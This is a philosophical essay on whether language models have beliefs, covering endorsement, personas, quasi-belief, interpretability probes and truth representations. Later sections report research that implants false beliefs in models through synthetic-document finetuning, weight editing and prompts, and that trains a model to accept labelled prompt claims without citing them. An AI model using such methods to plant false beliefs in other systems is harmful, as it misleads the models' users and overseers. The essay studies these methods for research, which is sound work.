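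These reasons count against some beliefs more than others. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers suggests that a network would encode standing attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations, its patterns of activity while processing a text. Whatever lets the assistant give the boiling point of water is presumably in the weights, and so available in everyone's conversations, while the information that Anna is at 3,000 metres is available only in hers. One could perhaps ascribe general beliefs about water to the trained network, but not a belief about where Anna is.

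The hardware is a worse candidate. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and that a single chip often handles many people's conversations at once. If Anna were talking to a chip, she could be moved to a different one between messages without noticing, and each chip would often be handling other people's conversations at the same time.

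In a seminar abstract that the Simons Foundation published as *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his fuller explanation. Each time the system replies, some running copy of a model receives the conversation so far, and the thread is the series of these copies. The copies needn't be of the same model, so Anna's conversation partner can survive when the company switches her to a different model.

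Jonathan Birch thinks there is no such lasting partner. In his view, only the written record lasts through a conversation, and that is too little to connect the mental states of one moment with those of the next. A doctor who takes over a patient with only her predecessor's notes does not become the same person as her predecessor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that an online shopping cart is a real, lasting thing, even though computers around the world maintain it. But a shopping cart is little more than a record of what someone wants to buy, and Birch already accepts that the record of a conversation lasts.

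Beckmann and Butlin have a better reply, based on how these networks work. As a network processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it stores vectors that encode information about that token. When it processes later tokens, it searches these vectors for relevant information and uses what it finds. To predict what follows the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions.

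The amount of information a system passes on proves little by itself, because a system can pass on a lot without having beliefs. A rhyming experiment provides more specific evidence. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the line. It then influenced the words leading up to "rabbit", much as an intention would, although "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the text.

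On this basis, Beckmann and Butlin prefer what they call a virtual instance, a single model running in a single conversation. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it couldn't use the stored vectors. It would have to process the text again and might produce another ending, such as "habit". A second copy of the *same* model would rebuild almost the same vectors, so moving to another server needn't interrupt anything important. The choice between a thread and a virtual instance matters little for Anna's report, because a new model would probably give the same boiling point, although we might then say that the believer had changed.

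### The assistant and Dr Bramble

Anna asks the assistant to help her write a comic play in which one character, Dr Bramble, insists that water boils at 50 degrees. To write his lines well, the network has to keep track of this. When Bramble sterilises his instruments, for example, he should heat the water to 50 degrees and announce that it is boiling.

The network therefore represents the proposition that water boils at 50 degrees and uses it to choose words, but needn't endorse it. A human playwright could do the same while knowing the temperature at which water really boils. At most, she endorses the proposition that *Bramble believes* that water boils at 50 degrees. If A is the playwright and p is the proposition about water, E(A, Bramble believes that p) doesn't imply E(A, p).

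The wider functional role explains the difference. Bramble's opinion guides what the assistant writes only because Anna has asked for a play. If she interrupts to ask how to make stream water safe to drink, his opinion should have no effect on the answer.

The harder question is whether the assistant is just another character. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats the underlying model as a simulator that generates many possible characters at once. On this view, the network writes "100 degrees" because a helpful assistant would say it, just as it writes "50 degrees" because Bramble would. The network could then represent both opinions without endorsing either.

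That wouldn't settle whether the assistant itself believes anything. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters of this kind may have minds of their own. The paper begins with two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum predicts the queen's behaviour by thinking about what she believes and wants. Yet the queen doesn't have a mind, because Roberta's beliefs and her wish to keep the game going explain the same behaviour, as well as what happens when the players stop to argue about the rules.

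Keeling and Street think the assistant differs from the queen because it has no counterpart to Roberta. Several copies or models may contribute to one conversation, and a trained model's output outside conversations is often hard to interpret psychologically. The assistant also differs from Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because people can check their predictions of its answers against what it writes. Two people who separately imagined Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree.

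Their argument relies on interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs if ascribing them predicts its behaviour efficiently and well enough. They set aside whether this view is true, but it does distinguish the assistant from Bramble. If the assistant has a mind, its aim of writing a good play explains Bramble's lines, so we don't need to ascribe a mind to Bramble, just as we don't need to ascribe one to the queen.

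Beckmann and Butlin reach a similar position from evidence about the network's internal workings. They use "persona" for a stable pattern of dispositions that can recur and that people can interpret as a character's beliefs and values. Developers train models so that the helpful assistant is the usual persona. Beckmann and Butlin therefore also take seriously the idea that the believer is, roughly, a persona in one conversation or a persona across all of a model's conversations. They also report an experiment suggesting that how the network internally marks claims as true or false depends on its current persona. If so, it may be hard to find any opinion that belongs to the network rather than to one of its personas.

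Whether a language model endorses anything can therefore depend on whether we take the subject to be the network or the assistant persona. The figure of 100 degrees may guide the network's output only because the text calls for an assistant, much as Alston's commander bases his orders on an assumption he made for that purpose. The assistant persona has no such further reason for using the figure. Someone can therefore consistently deny that the network believes that water boils at 100 degrees and accept that the assistant does. The persona in Anna's own conversation seems the best candidate for having beliefs, since it could also have beliefs about Anna.

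### From representing to endorsing

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about language models to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The disagreement about belief begins with how much a system needs, besides representations, to hold a belief.

In a paper on whether ChatGPT has a mind, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein consider both its internal representations and its dispositions to act. They argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of most of the main philosophical theories of representation. On some of these theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, while on others, what it represents depends on how the system uses it. For instance, suppose a pattern of activity regularly occurs when a text is about boiling water, and altering the pattern changes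 what the model writes about boiling water. The pattern then meets a simple version of both conditions.

But a representation of Bramble's opinion could meet these conditions too, so Goldstein and Levinstein are right to ask about action as well. They consider the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive. One difficulty is that a model that only writes text has few ways to act on a belief about water. If Anna's assistant also controlled a kettle and set it to 90 degrees in the hut and 100 at the seaside, we would have better evidence that its answers weren't just suitable words.

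Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we should begin with what models plainly do. Anna asked a question, and the assistant answered it. Answering a question suggests knowing the answer, and anyone who knows something believes it. They conclude from connections of this kind that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They reply to objections about models' mistakes by pointing out that people also make mistakes and still have beliefs.

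They are right that descriptions of how a network computes its answers don't by themselves show that it has no beliefs. But their starting point needs support. A press officer can answer a question without believing what she says, and Bramble's reply to Anna's question may look like an answer without expressing a belief. To tell which answers express beliefs, we have to look at what else the system does, so the wider functional role matters again.

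Others would deny that the assistant literally answered her. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) proposes that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe, and that the outputs have meaning only within it. The outputs can still be useful. When Joan tells a beginner to find Arcturus by following the curve of the Plough's handle, neither of them thinks there is a plough in the sky, but the beginner still finds the star. Likewise, Anna could learn the boiling point of water from the assistant, although her report about its beliefs would be true only within the make-believe.

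Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these outputs have no literal meaning because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that models have no beliefs, since a dog can believe there is a cat in the garden without producing any meaningful sentences. Their premise that models lack the right intentions is also close to what those who think language models have beliefs dispute, so it can't settle the disagreement by itself.

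Shanahan gives a more practical reason for caution in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He says a simple chatbot can't fully take part in human practices concerning truth because it doesn't live in the world its users share. A user can't point to a pot and have the chatbot look to see whether the pot is full of water. But he thinks caution about the word "belief" becomes less necessary as developers add abilities such as processing images. If Anna photographs her pot and the assistant changes its answer on seeing that the pot is empty, this objection is much weaker.

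### Superficialism and belief*

Arguments about what happens inside the network may be beside the point. Whether someone is shy depends on how she acts and feels around strangers, and we don't need to examine her brain to find out. Schwitzgebel thinks of belief in a similar way. He uses "superficialism" for the view that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on certain superficial facts about it. Behaviourists count only outward behaviour, including what someone would say and do in other circumstances, but a superficialist can also count facts about experience.

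Superficialism is a view about what makes something a believer, and the relevant facts are about the believer, whoever describes it. The name is easy to misunderstand here because Chalmers's account also has a surface level, the reported belief relation, above the deeper state of endorsing. Superficialism isn't about that relation, so a superficialist can accept both of Chalmers's levels. On this view, Lois endorses the content that Superman can fly because of how she is disposed to act and react, and context still affects reports of her beliefs about Clark Kent.

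On Schwitzgebel's theory, a belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. If so, we can't tell whether the assistant fully believes anything without knowing whether it feels anything. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel avoids this problem with a modified concept, "belief\*", that leaves questions about consciousness aside. The assistant could then believe\* that water boils at 100 degrees if it gives that figure reliably, uses it in calculations and corrects people who get it wrong.

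This gives researchers something they can investigate, and it also covers unstable cases. Suppose the assistant says 100 degrees when Anna asks directly but relies on 95 when it works out cooking times. Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between believing seems to fit, and there may be no hidden fact about its real opinion. But how well belief\* indicates endorsement depends on which dispositions we include. If we considered only direct questions, a system that had memorised a few sentences would qualify.

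### Is quasi-belief too cheap?

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" in this situation. By his definition, which Congdon quotes, a system quasi-believes that p if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p" under an appropriate method of interpretation. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief itself, whereas Chalmers uses it only to define a new word.

Saying that the assistant quasi-believes something doesn't imply that it lacks a real belief. Joan's friends can interpret her behaviour too, so she quasi-believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus as well as believing it. Anna could say "quasi-believes" and predict the assistant's answers just as well, without having to defend a theory of mind.

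Chalmers concedes that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them, because one can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon thinks this makes the idea too weak to help. He mentions ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out words its users typed and turned them into questions. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the user, yet it seems quite unlike a modern language model.

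If someone types "Water boils at 100 degrees", ELIZA might ask why they say so, and it will reply in much the same way to "Water boils at 50 degrees". Nothing it does supports interpreting it as believing one and not the other, so it doesn't quasi-believe that water boils at 100 degrees. Anna's assistant corrects the wrong figure, adjusts the right one for altitude and uses it to explain why her potatoes are taking so long. So even if ELIZA has a few quasi-attitudes, the definition still distinguishes it from the assistant by how many each has and what they are about.

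A program that only looks up boiling points by altitude in a table is a harder case. One could interpret it as believing much of what the assistant believes on this narrow topic, so it would have some of the same quasi-beliefs even if it had no understanding of heat or water. Chalmers introduced the term to avoid such questions, so this isn't a fault in it, but it does mean that quasi-belief can't replace endorsement in the formula for belief reports unless we also adopt interpretationism or require a much wider range of behaviour.

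Congdon also objects that a single instruction can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain will say the opposite of what it said before. He concludes that these states are predictions about what fits the context rather than anything psychological. That may be right in some cases, but we also have to consider what the model says outside the role. If Anna's assistant returns to 100 degrees as soon as she asks about her drinking water, the best interpretation is that it quasi-believed this all along and was writing a part. If it still recommends 50 degrees, we have reason to say that its quasi-beliefs have changed, or that she is now talking to a different persona. Chalmers requires enough consistency for interpretation to work, not consistency on every topic.

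In *Propositional Interpretability*, Chalmers also introduces a broader class of "generalized propositional attitudes". Their contents need not be structured like sentences, and a system can have them without having a mind. For example, a mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be right or wrong, although no sentence expresses exactly what it shows. Chalmers says we can see the mouse, or a bee sensing its environment, as "endorsing" such a structure. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming at 70.

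This is the closest he comes to applying endorsement to machines, but it sets a very low bar for endorsing something. The thermostat's reading only switches the heating on or off. A bee that used the same map to find flowers, avoid a hedge and get home would come closer to holding something true in the sense that matters for belief, because it would use the map for several purposes. Chalmers allows for such distinctions. He thinks several notions are close to the ordinary one of belief, and that disputes about which of them is *really* belief are partly verbal. Congdon asks whether a language model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. If Chalmers is right, we can answer by saying which of the further conditions on belief the model meets.

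### What each account of endorsing would require

On the functional account, the state behind the assistant's answer has to guide whatever it says and does about boiling water, not just for one purpose, as Bramble's opinion does. For example, if the assistant works out that food cooks more slowly in the hut, it should allow for this when it plans dinner.

Accounts based on regulation for truth add a condition about evidence. A common objection is that language models don't value truth, because developers train them to predict the next word. Chalmers replies that developers usually go on to reward true answers, and that even without those rewards, a system may need mostly true beliefs to predict text well. The second reply is weaker, because predicting what flat-earthers write sometimes means saying that the Earth is flat.

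What would change the assistant's answer matters more. If Anna insists, without giving a reason, that water boils at 70 degrees in the hut, and the assistant agrees, its answer was sensitive to her approval. Suppose instead that she sends a photograph of a thermometer reading 88 degrees in boiling water, and the assistant considers whether the air pressure is low or the thermometer is faulty. A state regulated for truth should respond to evidence in this way. Unreliability alone doesn't rule out belief, since people are often wrong too. Chalmers suggests that if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it may have a false belief.

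To meet Singh's commitment account, the assistant would have to hold its representation to the standard of being correct only if it is true. Giving reasons when Anna asks for them isn't enough, because a press officer can give reasons for a claim without believing it. The assistant would also have to treat a mistake about water as its own and correct any conclusions it had drawn from that mistake. This requires a subject that lasts long enough to have a commitment. A thread could take responsibility for what it told Anna an hour ago, but not for what another thread told someone else. The trained network produces incompatible statements in different conversations every day, so it is a poor candidate for such commitments. Even with a suitable subject, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant was exercising a normative power or had only learned how people behave when they do.

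Overgaard and Salice's account is the most demanding. The Argument from Endorsement implies that the assistant believes water boils at 100 degrees only if it is disposed to judge consciously that it does. The assistant wouldn't show that it has this disposition by saying that the claim seems true, because it could have learned to say so from the many similar statements by people in its training texts.

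It is also unclear which thing would be conscious. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks the only plausible candidates are the hardware and the individual "forward pass", a single run through the network that produces one token. Anna is talking to neither, since a forward pass is over almost immediately and a piece of hardware may be serving hundreds of other people. Even if one of them consciously judged that water boils at 100 degrees, the judgement wouldn't automatically belong to the assistant, just as the judgements of the tiny people inside Jack don't belong to Jack. So someone who accepts the conscious-judgement account has to find one subject that has experiences and lasts through the conversation.

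### Matching Anna's words

Even if the assistant endorses something about water, Anna's report is true only if what it endorses matches her that-clause closely enough. One might doubt that what it endorses could be about water, since the system has only ever processed data. But as with Oscar and his twin, this may depend on its surroundings as well as on what is inside it. If developers on Twin Earth trained a network on letter-for-letter identical texts, its weights could be exactly the same, but any beliefs it would express with the word "water" would presumably be about XYZ.

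This suggests that the assistant might think of water as, roughly, whatever the people who wrote its training texts call "water". Those people drank water and washed in it. The physics pupil thought about entropy in a similar way, through his teacher's use of the word. Chalmers says that language models arguably inherit meanings from the natural language they use, and that they can represent at least the structure of the world outside language. Anna thinks of water as the stuff in her pot, but coordination doesn't require the assistant to think of it the same way. If her friend only wants to know what answer to expect, the assistant's way of thinking of water is probably good enough.

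Chalmers also proposes that interpreters who can't settle which liquid a system is thinking about could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". It is unclear what "here" would refer to for a language model, because a thread that runs in several data centres in turn has no obvious location. When Anna says that water boils at 90 degrees "here", the assistant can think of the place as where Anna is, even if it has no location itself.

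The truth of her report also varies with context, even if what the assistant endorses stays the same. Let's suppose it endorses the claim that water boils at 100 degrees at sea level and at about 90 degrees in the hut. In a seaside kitchen, "The model believes that water boils at 100 degrees" would be true, because everyone would take sea level for granted. In the hut, the same sentence would be false if people were discussing the pot on the stove. An American who meant degrees Fahrenheit would be wrong to use it in either place.

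Finally, a system could endorse contents that no English sentence expresses. Chalmers thinks that interpreting AI systems may require new notation for this reason. For example, a model might group liquids in a way that matches no category in chemistry or cooking, and rely on that grouping successfully in all its predictions. It would then hold something true, but no English that-clause could report what it holds true.

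## Tests of whether language models hold true what they represent

Suppose engineers look inside Anna's assistant while it is helping with her play. They find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the text concerns water boiling at 50 degrees. The network evidently represents that proposition, but there are several possible reasons why:

- It may only be processing the words, as the student does when she reads about the bridge in a textbook exercise.
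- It may be keeping track of what Dr Bramble believes.
- It may be supposing that water boils at 50 degrees because Anna's prompt (the text she gives the model) says so.
- The assistant may hold the proposition true, perhaps because someone trained it on false chemistry books.

The assistant can write "water boils at 50 degrees" in any of these cases, so the engineers learn very little from the sentence and have to look at what else the representation does. If the assistant is only representing Bramble's opinion, that opinion should have no effect once Anna asks about her drinking water. If the assistant is supposing that water boils at 50 degrees, it may also use the figure in her cooking times, but it should drop it when she asks for the real boiling point. If it holds the proposition true, it should give her bad advice about the stream without being told to assume anything.

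### Finding a board inside a network

To find out what a network represents, researchers often use a probe, which is a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes an example from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on a grid. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game and then looked for the state of the board in its activations. To test whether the network represents that there is a black tile on square e4, researchers can proceed as follows:

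1. They run the network on many games and record its activations after each move. Each record is a long list of numbers, x.
2. They label each record according to whether e4 really held a black tile at that point.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the records. A common kind of probe computes P(black on e4) = σ(w · x + b). It multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant.
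4. They try the probe on games that they didn't use in training.

If the probe still does well, the activations carry information about e4, but the network may not use that information. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her wrist, but the child doesn't consult her wrist to find out how old she is.

Researchers therefore also take a position in which the probe detects a black tile on e4, change the activations until it detects a white one, and let the network continue. Chalmers reports that the network then makes moves that suit a white tile on e4 better than a black one. He thinks this makes a stronger case that the system has a propositional attitude about the board.

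The result gives some support to the functional account of endorsement, because the representation guides what the network does, although it guides only one activity. A human player thinking two moves ahead also represents boards she knows aren't in front of her, and she can discuss a famous game without confusing it with her own. The Othello experiment tests for the position in the current game, so it doesn't show whether the network can represent a position without treating it as the actual one.

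### Contents are easier to find than attitudes

Chalmers thinks that present methods are better at finding what a system represents than at finding its attitude to that content. If researchers discovered that a system represents Australians as unsuccessful, they would still need to know whether the system believed this, was trying to bring it about, or was supposing it.

He grants that probes apply to "belief-like" attitudes, but objects that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities. To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. They can look up whether e4 holds a black tile, but they have no independent record of a system's goals.

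Probes may also fail to establish even belief-like attitudes. Belinda Li and colleagues trained a network on short texts about an imaginary world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". They could then use probes on its activations to determine whether the chest contained the key in that world. Someone reading a detective novel also keeps track of where the key is, without believing that the key exists. So the probes may have found a record of what is true *according to the text*. Chalmers seems right to count the experiment as evidence that the network represents the proposition, but the experiment doesn't show that the network holds it true.

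Other methods have related problems. Kevin Meng and colleagues found a part of a language model whose activity helped it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can retrain that part so that the model answers "Rome" instead, and it may then advise tourists to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who thought the tower was in Rome could.

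Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into millions of features, many of which seem to correspond to concepts. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept mentioning the bridge. This identifies a concept, but it doesn't identify a proposition or show that the model holds one true. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions and sometimes states attitudes, but Chalmers warns that it often misreports the processes that produced an answer and leaves much of them out.

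### Why not offer the model a bet?

Economists have a neat way to find out how confident a person is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a payment rule that rewards people for stating their real degree of confidence. Someone who announces a confidence of x in a proposition receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real confidence is c, she can expect to receive

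c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²)

The slope of this expression with respect to x is 2(c − x), so the expected payment rises until x reaches c and then falls. The canvasser who gives Ortiz a 40 per cent chance would expect 76 cents if she announced 0.4, but only 40 cents if she claimed to be certain.

Language models can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether they would care about it if they could. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models' behaviour was still quite limited. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a canvasser's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a degree of confidence. The model would use these tags, along with other information, to produce its output. The tags resemble those in Gilbert's libraries.

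### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that such a representation should meet. All four come in degrees:

- **Accuracy.** It should mostly mark true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts should be roughly consistent with one another, and should stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. It should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
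- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use it as one would use a belief to decide what to write.

Early research showed that accuracy alone can be misleading. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to identify true sentences, and the probes did very well on their data. But Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

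Researchers can easily add negations to their data, but many other properties may coincide with truth. A probe might pick out sentences that are true and easy to check online, or sentences that most people in Western countries believe. Researchers can't separate these properties from truth by including claims about free will or the right theory of quantum gravity, because they don't know which of those claims are true.

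Accuracy is also weak evidence of endorsement. People endorse many falsehoods, and the network may represent many truths accurately because it is tracking what chemists would say. Regulation for truth doesn't require accuracy, since that account concerns how a state would respond to evidence. A state can also be accurate without responding to evidence, as a stopped clock is twice a day. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy mainly because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well, and they hope to look for false beliefs once they can reliably identify true ones.

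Researchers can test a system for coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Collin Burns and colleagues built a probing method on this idea, but it also handled negations poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence isn't enough to identify belief, because too many other properties are coherent, such as being true in some other possible world.

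This is the difficulty with Dr Bramble. If Anna has thought carefully about her play, everything true in Bramble's world may be consistent, so a coherent representation could be a record of that world. Suppositions can be just as coherent. The engineer's colleague, for example, has to keep hers consistent to derive anything useful from them.

Uniformity is more a practical need of researchers than a part of endorsement. It would let them train a probe on statements about cities and use it to find out what a model thinks about job applicants. But a model might hold propositions true in different ways in different domains. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this. The direction in a network's activity that separated true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would in some sense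 have beliefs, even without a single representation of truth.

The most important criterion for endorsement is therefore use. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. In a similar test, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether sentences were true and altered the activity that seemed to encode the answer.

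But models can use suppositions too. The assistant would also recommend the newspaper if Anna told it to assume that umbrellas leak. Herrmann and Levinstein require a use "appropriate for belief". On the functional account, this means the wider role that separates a believer from Alston's commander, and checking for that role takes many different tasks. They acknowledge that comprehensive tests of use don't yet exist, because nobody understands in enough detail how a model turns what it represents into what it writes.

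### Giving a model a false belief

False beliefs are particularly useful for testing because a model that merely repeats what is true will not show them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law), and others were subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane). The rest concerned recent events, from before or after the end of the model's training data.

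Slocum and colleagues compared three ways to implant a claim in a language model. The first was prompting. For each claim, another AI model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning. An AI model wrote many articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, and the researchers then trained the target model further on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

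One of the false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. To test how widely the model applied this claim, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate requires several steps of reasoning, including that hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents generally gave answers that fitted the false claims, though less often when the claims were egregious, while the edited models mostly did not.

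These tests barely distinguish a claim in a prompt from a belief. Slocum and colleagues found a difference when they challenged the models. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". They also had a second AI model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave the claim up, whereas the models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregious. Some of the trained models argued back, citing details from the invented documents.

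Slocum and colleagues also tried several ways of getting another model, Qwen3-32B, to reason longer about six of the claims, up to about 1,200 tokens, but this made little difference. The model sometimes mentioned that people commonly recommend 350 degrees but still settled on 450.

These results are good evidence for endorsement on the functional account. After training on the documents, the model applied a claim in tasks very unlike those documents, without being told to assume it. The prompted model behaved more like Alston's commander, who relies on an assumption until someone asks what he really thinks.

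But one could also say that the prompted model believed the claim briefly and then changed its mind, as people sometimes believe a persuasive leaflet until a friend argues with them. The challenges show that the model's attitude was easy to change, but it could still have held the claim true before them.

Resistance to argument does not always count in favour of belief either. If beliefs have to respond to evidence, a model that kept its claim however good the objections were would look less like a believer. The models trained on documents had processed thousands of texts that supported the claim, so some resistance was reasonable. A useful test would compare their responses to weak objections, such as Anna's bare insistence, with their responses to strong ones, such as her photograph of a thermometer.

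Some models also gave mixed results. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between believing fits this case well. The overall belief rates may not reflect other such cases, because Slocum and colleagues left out answers that were too ambiguous to classify.

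### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, using probes trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They applied the probes to sentences about the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. Most claims passed, but the most egregious did not. This held both for models trained on documents and for models that had only received a prompt.

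That last result is a problem for using a truth probe to detect endorsement. The probe classified the prompted models' claims as true, even though the models often abandoned those claims under challenge. The probe may have been detecting what the model was treating as true in the conversation, whether or not the model would stand by it. Beckmann and Butlin report an experiment in which a network's internal marking of truth depended on its persona, which suggests the same thing.

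A stricter test gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they left alone. They then trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but among claims implanted through documents, it missed all of those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

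Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features connected with hypothetical situations, which would fit the model supposing the claims rather than believing them, but also on features connected with how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have detected how the model learned a claim, rather than whether the model secretly disbelieved it. Similarly, Joan could probably tell which of her beliefs about Venus came from an astronomy book without doubting any of them.

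### Believing whatever the prompt says

Training a new model for every false claim takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed inside a special label in its prompt. They trained it on invented documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the label. Then they tested it on claims it hadn't been trained on, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. For example, they asked it roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

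The researchers wanted the model to treat the claim as something it already knew, not to play the part of a model that believes it. They therefore counted an answer as showing belief only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the label or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. This is a sensible way to look for supposition, because before training, when the model went along with a false claim, it almost always said where the claim had come from.

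On simple questions, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 0.09 in the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When users told the trained model twice that reliable sources contradicted it, it kept its claim less often than models trained on documents about that one claim. It was also more likely to cite the prompt for events after its training data ended, presumably because it had no other source for them.

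Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the claim without naming its source. Belief rates rose further on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the label. Learning to omit the label would not in itself make the model believe the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model using a technique called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how activity in a middle layer of the network will affect the output, and translates that activity into words, including words the model may never write. To do this, it multiplies the activity by a matrix fitted for that layer, then applies the model's own method for turning its final activity into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the label contained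 a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the trained model, they appeared about as weakly for a false claim as for a true one.

The experiment is evidence that the trained model wasn't marking the claim as false. It is less clear whether the model held the claim true. The absence of a "false" mark would show acceptance only if the network works like Gilbert's second library, where readers assume that an untagged book is non-fiction. A model in a neutral state, such as the one Kriegel calls entertaining, wouldn't mark the claim as false either.

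The model's opinion also depends on the label in an odd way, because Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings so that the model would return to its original opinion when the label was absent. This makes the label somewhat like Otto's notebook, except that Otto usually wrote the entries himself, while a researcher has just typed the contents of the label. If this is belief at all, it belongs to the model in one conversation and not to the trained network.

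But training on documents about a single claim can have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, and subtracted the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones, so a score of 1 would mean perfect discrimination. Models trained on documents about one claim lost much of the original model's ability to tell the two groups apart, whereas the model that used the label kept most of it. Training that leads a model to accept an implanted claim may therefore also make it readier to treat other inventions as real, which would be a more general change than acquiring one false belief.

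Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. Their main test claims came from the same generator as their training claims, and they studied fairly small models. They don't say they have produced belief in claims about a model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it.

### A workspace for reportable thoughts

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a system that makes a small part of the brain's information available to many other processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting a plan to go shopping, which people can describe and reason about, with the adjustments that keep them upright, which they can't. In their commentary *Does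 Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, locate the reported workspace in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could use the contents of this workspace for various tasks. Once "France" was active there, for example, the model could then recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When they prevented Claude from using the workspace, it could still talk normally, but it lost abilities that depended on more complex thinking.

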